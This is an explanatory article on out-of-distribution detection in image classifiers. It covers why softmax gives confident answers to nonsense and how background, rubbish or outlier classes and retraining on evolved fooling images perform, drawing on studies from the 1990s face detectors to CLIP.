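# Training image classifiers with background, garbage or outlier classes to suppress confident predictions on nonsense inputs

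## Why a classifier gives confident answers to nonsense

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, called its known classes. The number of known classes is written K. For example, K is 10 for a classifier that reads digits and 1,000 for one trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their outputs through many steps of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures.

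An image classifier can only choose among the classes it knows, even when a picture belongs to none of them. A digit reader shown television static still has only ten possible answers. Ideally, it would give each digit a probability of about 10%. But when Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the winning digit got an average probability of 91%.

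An obvious fix is to add junk images to the training set and label them as junk. Such examples, which belong to no known class, are called negatives, and researchers were using them before deep learning. Junk of a kind missing from the training set is harder to handle because of how the classifier computes its probabilities.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each known class. These scores are called logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so for logits z₁ to z_K:

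p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities always add up to 1. The highest of them is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose there are three classes and a picture gets the logits (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the first class gets 54.6 out of 58.3, or 93.6%. A second picture with logits (-1, -4, -5) also gets 93.6% for the first class, even though its lower scores look like weak evidence for every class. Subtracting 5 from each logit divides every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are calculated. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio between two classes' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their logits, so a lead of 3 makes one class about 20 times as probable as the other.

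Softmax therefore discards the overall level of the scores, even though that level can be informative. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The network's confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, too close to tell them apart, but the logits differed in size. The paper summarises the logits with an energy score, which is (up to sign) the logarithm of the softmax denominator. This quantity was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number. In the toy example above, it is 4.07 for the first picture and -0.93 for the second. *TriScore* (October 2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, still gives softmax's loss of the overall level as the reason why energy beats softmax confidence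 in many large-scale settings, but it also warns that some classes have larger logits than others whatever the picture.

### Two ways out of a forced choice

A classifier of this kind is "closed set", meaning it divides all of the probability among the known classes, with nothing left for "none of these". There are two standard ways to change that.

One option is to add an extra class, output K+1, and train it on negatives. Suppose the second toy picture gets a fourth logit of 3. Its exponential is about 20.1, while the other three sum to 0.39, so the first class's probability drops from 93.6% to about 1.8%, even though the original three logits are unchanged. The network also has to learn to keep the fourth logit low on real members of the known classes. A fourth logit of 3 on the first picture would cut the correct class's probability from 93.6% to 69.6%.

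In an older and cruder version, the extra output is a constant. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call this the traditional defence against "rubbish" inputs. With the fourth logit fixed at 0, the classifier's confidence is still 92.0% on the first picture but falls to 26.4% on the second, because the level of the other scores matters again when they are compared with a constant.

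The other way adds no output. The training procedure instead pushes the network to give each known class probability 1/K on every negative, and this instruction is the uniform target. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, write it as a second term in the quantity that training minimises:

average of −log p_y(x) over known examples + λ × average of H(U; p(x′)) over negatives

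The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct class y too little probability. In the second, H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the network's answer, which equals the average of −log p_i over the K classes, and λ sets the weight of the negatives. With three classes, H reaches its minimum of 1.10 when each class gets a probability of one third. For the 93.6% answer above, H is 2.40, so training on that picture as a negative would pull the three logits closer together. After such training, low confidence signals an outlier, and the user rejects inputs whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

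Both remedies have the same weakness. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult concede that one can always train an "other" class on uninteresting things one already knows about, but object that nobody can train on all possible unknown objects. An extra output lets the network classify nonsense separately, but whether it does so for a new nonsense input depends on what it learned from the nonsense in its training data.

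### Fooling images

Random static is a rather mild test, since nobody designed it to cause trouble. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that a classifier scores as highly as possible. They had hoped to get recognisable objects, but they mostly got fooling images, which people cannot recognise but the classifier assigns to a known class with high confidence.

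They used three methods, two of which rely on an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of images, changes them at random, and retains those that score better. Their variant stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks a stored image, mutates it, and runs the result through the classifier. The mutated image replaces the stored one in every class where it scores higher, so the best "lizard" can become the ancestor of the best "quilt".

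In the first method, direct encoding, the algorithm mutates raw pixel values, starting from random noise, and the results look like static. In the second, it mutates a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Running it over every position draws the picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) stresses that each CPPN draws only one image, unlike a modern image generator. A CPPN's internal functions include sines and bell curves, so it easily produces symmetry and repetition. For example, a bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate gives a picture whose left and right halves mirror each other. CPPNs can also draw recognisable things, some of which visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred by repeatedly choosing the images they liked.

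The third method, gradient ascent, needs access to the classifier's internals. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the probability of the target class, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and reached 99.99% confidence with images that remained mostly unrecognisable.

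None of the classifiers in these first experiments had been trained on negative examples. On MNIST, both the directly encoded and the CPPN-encoded images reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% across the thousand classes after 5,000 generations. The directly encoded images reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 classes evolution still produced a static-like image that was classified with at least 99% confidence.

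The network's median confidence of 88% on the CPPN images was about as high as its confidence on real photographs it labelled correctly. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same network on 50,000 real photographs and found a median confidence of 60.3% overall and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. Rejecting every image below 88% confidence would therefore have discarded more than half of the correctly labelled photographs and still accepted about half of the CPPN images.

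Static is less harmless at this scale than the 21.59% might suggest. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated both searches on AlexNet, the convolutional network from the original experiment, and on two later designs: ResNet-50, also a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. It also ran the searches for longer, allowing more queries to the classifier per class.

| Median confidence | CPPN, 2,000 queries | CPPN, 50,000 queries | Raw pixels, 8,000 queries | Raw pixels, 50,000 queries |
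|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% |

The short runs on AlexNet roughly reproduce the old numbers, and the long runs show that the old search for static stopped too early. ResNet-50 is the most resistant network, but its confidence still reaches 80%. SPOOF, a simpler search, starts from a black image and changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, keeping the change only if confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 queries, it had changed 1.25% of the image and raised ResNet-50's median confidence to 98.02%.

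### Regions far larger than their examples

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that so many nonsense images get confident answers because ordinary classifiers are discriminative models. Such a model learns the probability of a label given a picture, but not how probable the picture itself is. It only has to draw boundaries between the classes, and those boundaries extend through the entire space of possible pictures, including regions far from any training example.

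That space is enormous, since a 28-by-28 image with 256 shades of grey can take about 10^1888 forms. MNIST supplies 60,000 training examples, and a classifier trained on them assigns every other possible image to one of the ten digits. Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier that knows only the digits 0 and 6. It labels a 9 as a 6 because it has to choose one of the two. Spigler also notes that a randomly drawn image has a negligible chance of being recognisable. Nearly every image in the "6" region is therefore not a 6, and one far from the boundary can get very high confidence.

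The fooling images themselves fit this account. The evolved "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Evolution found features that separate the class from its rivals and had no reason to add the rest of the object. Bendale and Boult point out that a search can also do it the other way round, by pushing down the scores of the other classes, which shrinks the softmax denominator. The dogs and cats of ImageNet were the hardest classes to fake, perhaps because an image has to score high for one breed of spaniel and low for another that looks much the same. (Nguyen and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that the many dog and cat photographs had left the network less overfitted there.)

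Softmax is only part of the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of random noise and counted an error whenever an MNIST network gave any digit a probability above 50%. With softmax, the network erred on 98.35% of the samples, at an average confidence of 92.8%. They then replaced softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, so that the network could reject every digit. The error rate fell to 68%, which is still very high. A radial basis function network, whose confidence is high only near stored reference points, made no errors on the noise, but such networks generalise poorly to new examples of the real classes.

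Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this confidence to linearity. Ordinary networks behave much like linear functions, whose outputs grow more extreme further from the data, and later theory confirmed that softmax confidence can become arbitrarily high there. On this view, fooling a network doesn't require an elaborate evolutionary search, and the patterns in CPPN images come from the CPPNs. The two explanations are compatible, since one describes how much of the input space is assigned to each class and the other explains why confidence stays high across it.

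### Measuring whether a remedy works

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the known-class training data. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. A detector gives each input an outlier score, such as the negative of the classifier's confidence, and flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so a badly overconfident classifier can still be a decent detector. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, the MNIST network gave noise an average confidence of 91%, yet its AUROC on that noise was 90% because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

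FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the positives, so lower is better. Papers disagree about which inputs count as positives. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich count outliers, so an FPR95 of 30% means that a detector that catches 95% of outliers also flags 30% of ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues, like *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), count in-distribution inputs, so 30% means that a detector that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs also accepts 30% of outliers. FPR95 figures from the two conventions are not interchangeable, but AUROC is the same under either. FPR95 and AUROC also don't have to move together. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, while AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%.

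Both numbers normally come from a sampled test, in which the outliers are drawn at random from some dataset or noise source. A worst-case test uses inputs found by searching for high confidence, such as fooling images, and its results can be very different. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran 1,000 noise images through a CIFAR-10 network, it labelled none of them a truck. They then changed the noise by a single gradient step towards "truck", and every attempt succeeded in getting that label.

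"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests the obvious remedy of training the classifier on random noise. An MNIST network trained this way made no errors on noise and lost no accuracy on real digits, but noise altered by a single gradient step could still fool it.

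## Rubbish classes in digit readers and face detectors before deep learning

The constant extra output that Goodfellow and colleagues called a traditional defence goes back at least to 1990, when Matan, Kiang and colleagues presented *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures* at a US Postal Service technology conference. A machine that reads addresses needs a way to reject digits it can't read so that a person can look at the envelope, because a wrong digit may send the letter to the wrong town.

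In the account that Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) give in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Matan and colleagues had noticed that softmax can give a class a high score even when its logit shows very little activity. They therefore added a constant to the denominator:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(α) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The number α acts as the logit of an extra output that training never adjusts, and Matan and colleagues interpreted this output as "none of the above".

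The constant also changes what the network learns from real digits. Suppose the two toy pictures, with logits (4, 1, 0) and (-1, -4, -5), both belong to the first class. Plain softmax gives each a training penalty of 0.07, so training barely changes either answer. With α = 0, the penalty is 0.08 for the first picture but 1.33 for the second. To reduce it, the network has to raise the correct logit well above both α and the other logits. Real digits therefore end up with high logits, and a low overall level becomes a sign that something is wrong.

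However, training includes no nonsense inputs, so nothing in this procedure pushes their logits down. Suppose a smudge gets a logit of 10 for "3" and 0 for the other nine digits. With α = 0, the network still classifies it as a 3 with 99.95% confidence.

*Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993) proposes training a digit reader on actual examples of junk to improve its rejection. Dhamija and colleagues describe a trained background class as an extension of Matan's constant. In effect, the network computes a separate α for each picture and learns from the negatives when that value should be high.

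### Letting the detector choose its own negatives

Choosing which rubbish to train on was a pressing problem in face detection. A face detector moves a small window across a photograph, at many positions and scales, and decides each time whether the window contains a face. It has only one known class, so the negatives have to represent everything else a camera might record. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998) point out in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* that it is much harder to collect a representative sample of non-faces than of faces, which is easy.

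Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, solved this by collecting the detector's own mistakes. They used windows of 19 by 19 pixels and masked some pixels near the edge, leaving 283, so each window was a point in a 283-dimensional space. They started with 1,067 real faces, added rotated and mirrored copies to make 4,150, and summarised these with six clusters, each an elongated cloud of points around an average face.

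These six clusters described faces only roughly. Many patterns in ordinary scenes resemble a face when cut out of their surroundings, and some lay closer to the centre of a face cluster than certain real faces did. Sung and Poggio therefore built a reduced detector from the face clusters alone, ran it over a large set of random images, and kept its false alarms. They summarised the resulting 6,189 face-like patterns with six non-face clusters. These removed parts of the region that the detector had treated as faces, so a window very close to a non-face cluster would now count as a non-face even if it was also near a face cluster.

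The system measured two kinds of distance from each new window to each of the twelve clusters and passed these 24 numbers to a small neural network, which classified the window as a face or a non-face. Sung and Poggio trained this network on 47,316 windows, most of them non-faces.

Rowley and colleagues adapted the procedure for a neural network that looked at the pixels directly. Its window was 20 by 20 pixels, and its single output ranged from -1 (no face) to 1 (face). They had nearly 1,050 photographs of faces and made fifteen slightly altered versions of each. They collected the negatives during training:

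1. Generate 1,000 random images as the first negatives.
2. Train the network to output 1 for faces and -1 for negatives. After the first round, continue from the weights that the previous round produced.
3. Run the network on a photograph of scenery without any faces, and collect every window where the output is above 0. All of these are false alarms.
4. Pick up to 250 of the false alarms at random, add them to the negatives, and return to step 2.

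The first round uses only random images as negatives, which resembles the remedy that Goodfellow and colleagues later tried on MNIST. The later rounds are needed because a network trained only against random images still mistakes pieces of real scenery for faces.

Rowley and colleagues used 120 scenery photographs, which contained 146,212,178 windows across all positions and scales. A typical training run added about 8,000 of these windows to the negative examples, roughly one in 18,000. Some of them look a little like faces, and according to the paper, these force the network to learn the precise boundary between faces and non-faces.

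The 8,000 figure also gives indirect evidence of how training progressed. At 250 per photograph, the loop could have collected 30,000 negatives. If a run used each photograph once, most of the 120 photographs produced fewer than 250 false alarms, out of about 1.2 million windows each. However, the paper reports false-alarm rates for finished networks, with no figures from before the loop collected negatives and no comparison network trained on randomly chosen scenery.

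### How many false alarms remained

The 130 images in the main test came from the web, newspapers, other printed photographs and television, and contained 507 faces. The detector examined 83,099,211 windows. Rowley and colleagues tested four networks separately and then combined pairs of them, counting a detection only when both networks agreed.

| Version | Faces found | False detections | Windows per false detection |
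|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 91.1% | 945 | 87,935 |
| Network 2 | 92.5% | 862 | 96,402 |
| Network 3 | 90.9% | 738 | 112,600 |
| Network 4 | 92.1% | 819 | 101,464 |
| Networks 1 and 2, exact agreement | 86.6% | 79 | 1,051,888 |
| Networks 1 and 2, preferred version | 86.2% | 23 | 3,613,009 |
| Networks 1 and 2, strictest version | 77.9% | 2 | 41,549,605 |

The preferred version first discards isolated detections, since a real face usually triggers detections in several neighbouring windows and a false alarm often doesn't. It then keeps only the detections that both networks make in roughly the same place.

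A single network trained on harvested negatives made six or seven false detections per photograph. That is a low error rate for a detector that checks about 640,000 windows per photograph, but it would still annoy users. Most of the further reduction in false detections, from over 800 in total to 23, came from cleaning up and combining the outputs after training, which also removed some correct detections.

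The agreement figures also give some evidence about the gaps that the negatives left. Networks 1 and 2 were each trained on their own false alarms, which Rowley and colleagues expected to give them different biases. Only 79 false detections coincided exactly, less than a tenth of either network's total. Some of the others may have been only a pixel or two apart, but the sharp drop suggests that many errors were peculiar to one network and its training run. Still, if the two networks' errors had been unrelated, chance would have produced only about 0.01 coincidences in the whole test. The 79 shared windows presumably looked like faces at 20 by 20 pixels.

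Rowley and colleagues also compared their system with Sung and Poggio's on 23 of the photographs, which contained 155 faces. Their preferred version found 84.5% of the faces with 8 false detections. One version of Sung and Poggio's system found 81.9% with 13 false detections, and another found 76.8% with 5. Rowley and colleagues used about 9,000 negatives in total, while Sung and Poggio used well over 40,000. Having more negatives therefore didn't guarantee a better detector, though the two systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that the extra negatives were useless.

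### Why harvesting worked on photographs

Sung and Poggio wrote that a larger and more varied training set could make such a detector arbitrarily robust, because further training on misclassified patterns would easily correct its errors. This was a reasonable hope for ordinary photographs.

The 8,000 harvested negatives were very informative for such a small set. The network screened whole photographs and would have learned little more from the windows it already classified correctly, so the additions represented a good part of the 146 million windows in the scenery. A network that makes few mistakes on a large sample of photographic windows should also make few on new windows from similar photographs. The test photographs differed from the scenery in that they contained people and came from several media, but they also showed real places and things.

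The detector's rate of false detections depends heavily on the test images. Rowley and colleagues also ran the preferred version, with the same training negatives, on 1,001 frontal portraits from the FERET face database, most of which have plain backgrounds. It made one false detection per 21,260,822 windows, about one-sixth of its rate on the cluttered photographs.

Another reason is that the photographs weren't adapted to the detector's errors. After each round of training, the next scene was no more likely than before to contain the patterns the network still got wrong, so patterns that were rare in scenery still seldom turned up.

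A deliberate search removes this protection because it isn't limited to images a camera would produce. A detector that misclassifies only one in 100,000 windows from photographs could still misclassify a vast number of other images, and the search succeeds if it finds just one of them.

Rowley and colleagues replaced small patches of the test windows with noise to see which parts mattered most, and found that the networks relied mainly on the eyes, followed by the nose and the mouth. A search for patterns that fool the detector might therefore exploit dark spots in the right places, whether or not a person would see a face in them. But they tested the detector only on photographs, so their false-alarm rates come from a sample and put no limit on the worst case. The 2015 retraining on evolved fooling images has the same form as their loop, but its negatives come from a search aimed at the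 current network.

### Background classes in object detectors

Modern object detectors also need negative examples, because most of any photograph contains nothing they are trained to detect. According to Dhamija and colleagues, most of these detectors have two parts. One proposes regions of the image that might contain an object, and the other classifies each region. During training, the classifier gets an extra "background" class for regions without an object of interest.

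Dhamija and colleagues point out that this design assumes that if the network has learned to recognise its training backgrounds as background, it will also give the background class a higher probability than any known class for any other unknown input. For example, suppose a detector is trained to find cars and cyclists in city streets, with road surfaces, trees and shop fronts among its background examples. If it is later given an image of a sofa that has fallen off a lorry, the assumption is that it will give "background" a higher probability than "car" or "cyclist", even though it was never trained on sofas.

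According to Dhamija and colleagues, the assumption holds for most academic datasets because of how they were built, including PASCAL and MS-COCO, two standard collections for testing object detectors. A detector can therefore do well on these datasets without handling new kinds of background. They argue that the assumption may fail in the real world, where the variety of things to reject is nearly infinite.

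Dhamija and colleagues quote earlier work reporting that adding many background examples can also distort the features a detector learns, causing false positives between object categories that are easy to confuse. They knew of no earlier work that had formally tested whether a background class can handle inputs unlike any of the training backgrounds, although the approach already dominated object detection in 2018.

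## Retraining on evolved fooling images, 2015

Nguyen and colleagues expected readers to object that their networks had never seen a negative example. They therefore retrained networks on both MNIST and ImageNet with an extra class for CPPN images. Their loop resembles the one Rowley and colleagues used for faces:

1. Train network 1 on the known classes alone.
2. Evolve CPPN images that network 1 assigns to known classes with high confidence.
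3. Put a sample of these images in an extra class, and train network 2 on the enlarged training set.
4. Evolve new images against network 2, add a sample of them to the same extra class, train network 3, and so on.

One extra class is enough for every round, because an image that fools network 5 is junk in the same sense as one that fools network 1. Nguyen and colleagues sampled images from both the first and last generations of each evolutionary run to represent different types of image. Selection had had little effect by the first generation, so the sample was broader than the name "fooling images" suggests.

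The important difference from face detection is in step 4, which runs a new search for each new network's errors instead of using a fixed set of photographs.

### Fifteen networks on handwritten digits

For MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues started with 6,000 fooling images, which made the extra class about as large as each digit class. They added another 1,000 in each later round. By network 15, the extra class held 19,000 of the 79,000 training images, or about a quarter. Each search lasted 200 generations. The medians below cover the images from 30 separate runs.

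| Network | Fooling images in training | Median confidence of newly evolved images | Error on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.99% | 0.94% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42% | 0.87% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 99.83% | 0.87% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52% | 0.83% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 97.55% | 0.96% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 99.68% | 0.99% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13% | 0.98% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 99.96% | 1.01% |
| 9 | 13,000 | 99.51% | 0.86% |
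| 10 | 14,000 | 99.48% | 0.94% |
| 11 | 15,000 | 98.62% | 0.93% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 99.97% | 0.98% |
| 13 | 17,000 | 99.93% | 0.90% |
| 14 | 18,000 | 99.15% | 0.96% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15% | 0.95% |

The retraining didn't work. Median confidence dropped to 72.52% for network 4 and 76.13% for network 7, but rose back above 97% for the next network each time. Nguyen and colleagues give no reason for the dips. They followed a single sequence of networks, so the dips may be due to chance in how those two networks trained.

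Network 15 classified half of the new images as digits with at least 99.15% confidence, even though it had an extra class for such images. At that confidence, the predicted digit is more than 116 times as probable as the extra class, so its logit is more than 4.7 higher.

The error rates show that the network learned to recognize its negatives. Nguyen and colleagues kept 1,000 fooling images out of training in the first round and 100 in each later round, and they measured errors with and without these images. Network 15 misclassified 0.79% of the combined 12,300 test images and 0.95% of the 10,000 digits. That is about 97 mistakes, 95 of them on digits, which leaves only about two among the 2,300 held-out fooling images. By the same calculation, network 2 misclassified about 25 of 1,000 fooling images.

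Network 15 therefore recognized fooling images like those in its training set almost perfectly, but a new search still found images that it classified as digits with high confidence. Testing it only on leftover images from earlier rounds would have made the problem look solved.

The extra class barely affected accuracy on real digits, where the error rate stayed between 0.83% and 1.01% throughout, so the need to protect that accuracy doesn't explain the failure either. Retraining failed because the class didn't cover the regions of image space that the evolutionary algorithm searched next.

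### One round on photographs

Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 fooling images in class 1,001, about seven times as many as the roughly 1,300 photographs in an ordinary class. They trained network 2 on the enlarged set and evolved CPPN images against it for 5,000 generations, as before. Median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

The extra class of fooling images didn't reduce accuracy on real photographs, since both networks mislabelled 42.6% of those in the validation set. Adding 2,000 held-out fooling images to the test lowered network 2's error to 41.0%, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the extra class being easier than the others.

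The large number of negatives seems to have been essential. Nguyen and colleagues report that training on negatives didn't prevent fooling without this imbalance, though they give no figures for that version. Over-representing the extra class didn't have the same benefit on MNIST, so the number of negatives alone can't explain the difference between the two datasets.

They suspect that CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. Photographs have irregular textures and shading, whereas a CPPN generates images from smooth mathematical functions. A network could use that difference to reject CPPN images in general without rejecting many photographs. MNIST digits are just a few pale strokes on a plain background, so CPPN images can resemble them much more closely, and differences in style would be less useful for telling them apart.

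Nguyen and colleagues tested what network 2 had learned by giving it 70 CPPN images that visitors to Picbreeder had bred. These images were recognisable and unlike anything in network 2's training data. The network put 45 of them (64%) in the extra class. They conclude that it had learned features common to CPPN images in general, which would help explain why it was hard to evolve new ones that fooled it.

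This is generalisation to unseen images, but not quite the kind one would want. The extra class was meant to catch images that people can't recognise, but people had recognised and named these. A network without the extra class often gave such pictures a label related to the breeder's name for them. So network 2 had learned something closer to "drawn by a CPPN" than to "not a picture of anything". A nonsense image made by another method might lack the features that network 2 used to detect CPPN images.

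Nguyen and colleagues attacked the retrained networks only with CPPN images, not with mutated raw pixels or gradient ascent. They retrained the ImageNet network only once, which took about ten days on the graphics processor they used. Another round would have been useful, because on MNIST confidence twice dropped with one network and recovered with the next.

A longer search might also have raised the 11.7%, as it raised the CPPN medians for all three ordinary networks that Gupta and colleagues attacked. It is unknown whether network 2's figure would have risen less than theirs.

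### Combining three networks

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a defence that used no negative examples, an ensemble of three networks with different designs (CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet). They then evolved images to maximise the networks' average confidence in the target class. For that average to reach 90%, each network must give the class at least 70%.

After 4,000 generations, evolution had still reached scores of 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The highest score was 100%. The median was 65.2%, compared with 88.1% for a single network, although the search against the single network ran for 1,000 more generations.

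In face detection, requiring two networks to agree had removed most false alarms. The ensemble provides much weaker protection here because evolution can select directly for images that the networks agree on. An image that fools only one of the three networks gets a low average score, and the search replaces it as soon as it finds an image that scores better on the other two.

Different networks also make some of the same mistakes, which the search can exploit. Nguyen and colleagues tested images evolved against one network on another with the same design and training data but different random starting values. On ImageNet, the second network chose the same label for 64.4% of the images, but both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1%. The overlap was smaller between different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet,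 and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Most fooling images therefore exploited quirks of one design, but a search that checks all three networks can find the exceptions.

### Repeating the test on later networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the full fifteen-network loop on a more recent design. The closest follow-up on ordinary image classifiers is a single round of retraining by Gupta and colleagues. They added a 1,001st class to AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, trained it on 10,000 fooling images, and kept another 2,000 for validation. They then ran three searches against the retrained networks. Each cell in the table shows the median confidence before and after retraining.

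| Network | CPPN, 2,000 queries | Raw pixels, 50,000 queries | SPOOF, 50,000 queries before and 150,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Only one of the nine combinations, ResNet-50 against raw-pixel noise, shows a large improvement. Its mean confidence was still 16.06%, far above the median of 2.60%, so some classes remained easy to fake. The 2015 median of 11.7% could hide a similar group of vulnerable classes.

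After retraining the classifier, Gupta and colleagues gave SPOOF, their search that changes one pixel at a time, three times as many queries. They did this because the classifier's confidence in the search's images was still rising at the original limit. They conclude that the extra class slows this search but does not stop it.

Confidence fell by only 7 percentage points in the AlexNet experiment, compared with 76 in the 2015 one, although the network design, the CPPN search and the number of negatives were similar. The most obvious difference is how much of the network was trained. Gupta and colleagues trained only the last layer, which calculates each logit as a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract. The new output could therefore only use features the network had already learned for distinguishing photographs. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network for 450,000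 steps, so the earlier layers could also learn features of CPPN images.

If this explanation is right, the 2025 figures show that adding an extra class to a finished network with little further training doesn't work, but they don't show what full retraining would do for ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16. The two experiments also differ in other details, so comparing them can't establish whether the explanation is right. A direct test would retrain every layer of a modern network and repeat the search over several rounds.

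### Negatives that change during training

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment closer in spirit to the original loop, but on a different kind of model. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* studied CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a written caption. A good match typically scores about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers evolved single images that scored highly for many captions at once. One image aimed at 25 ImageNet classes outscored 97.92% of the real photographs of those classes.

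As one remedy, they trained CLIP further on ImageNet and added two negatives to every batch, a random noise image and an evolved fooling image. Both were paired with a caption reserved for junk, which served as an extra class. After each training step, they ran one step of evolution so that the fooling image kept adapting to the changing network. With 20 images per batch, one pass through ImageNet takes roughly 65,000 steps. That is far more rounds than Nguyen and colleagues ran, though each round changed the network and the fooling image only slightly.

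After the training, Freiberger and colleagues found that the noise and the original fooling image scored well below real photographs. But when they evolved a new fooling image from scratch against the finished model, it scored about as well as the average real photograph for every target label.

This repeats the MNIST result on a far larger model, but it isn't strong evidence against adaptive negatives in general, because the procedure followed only one evolving fooling image at a time and used a very low learning rate. The model may have learned to suppress confident predictions on that image and similar ones, while its predictions on other inputs changed little. A search that supplied many different fooling images at every step might do better.

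Another of their remedies, which used no negatives, moved CLIP's internal representations of pictures and captions closer together. Before the change, one fooling image outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in its target classes. Afterward it outscored only 3.2%, but a new image made against the altered model outscored 63.2%. The change made fooling images harder to find, but testing with the old image alone would have greatly exaggerated the benefit.

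Freiberger and colleagues also trained a separate network to screen out fooling images before they reach CLIP. Half of its 60,000 training images were fooling images, made by slightly altering photographs. It correctly classified 99.01% of its test images, which came from the same procedure. However, Network 15 did similarly well on held-out images, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how the screening network would handle a search for images that fool it.

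### Distorted photographs as an extra class

In *AdvFoolGen* (2020), Ding, Thakur and Li trained a generator that takes a photograph and some noise and produces a distorted version. The distortion pushes the classifier towards the two classes with the lowest predicted probability for the original. The results keep some of the photograph's colours and shapes, so they are only partly nonsense. They fall between fooling images and adversarial images, which are recognisable pictures altered to cause a mistake.

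Ding and colleagues tried three ways of labelling distorted images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. First, they gave each distorted image the label of its original. Second, they created ten new classes, such as "distorted frog" alongside "frog". With both schemes, the network classified only about 25% of the distorted test images correctly and became much worse on ordinary photographs. Third, they put all the distorted images in one extra class, which the network learned with about 95% accuracy.

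In the attack, the retrained network still failed to assign between 27.3% and 58.1% of the generated images to the extra class, depending on the stage of training at which the generator had produced them. Ding and colleagues explain that the generator's output changes as it trains, so a network trained on images from one stage can still misclassify those from another. Training on images from more stages didn't solve the problem, because it significantly reduced accuracy on both ordinary and distorted images.

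These escape rates probably overstate the danger. Ding and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier assigned the image to any class but the extra one, so a distorted frog classified as a frog would count as a failure of the defence, though many people would accept that answer. The rates also include images classified with low confidence. Unlike in the 2015 experiment, the extra class noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 92.42% to 88.05%.

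Thakur, Ding and Li also ran a related test without an extra class. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), they retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial images with their true labels. The results depended heavily on which of several attacks they used.

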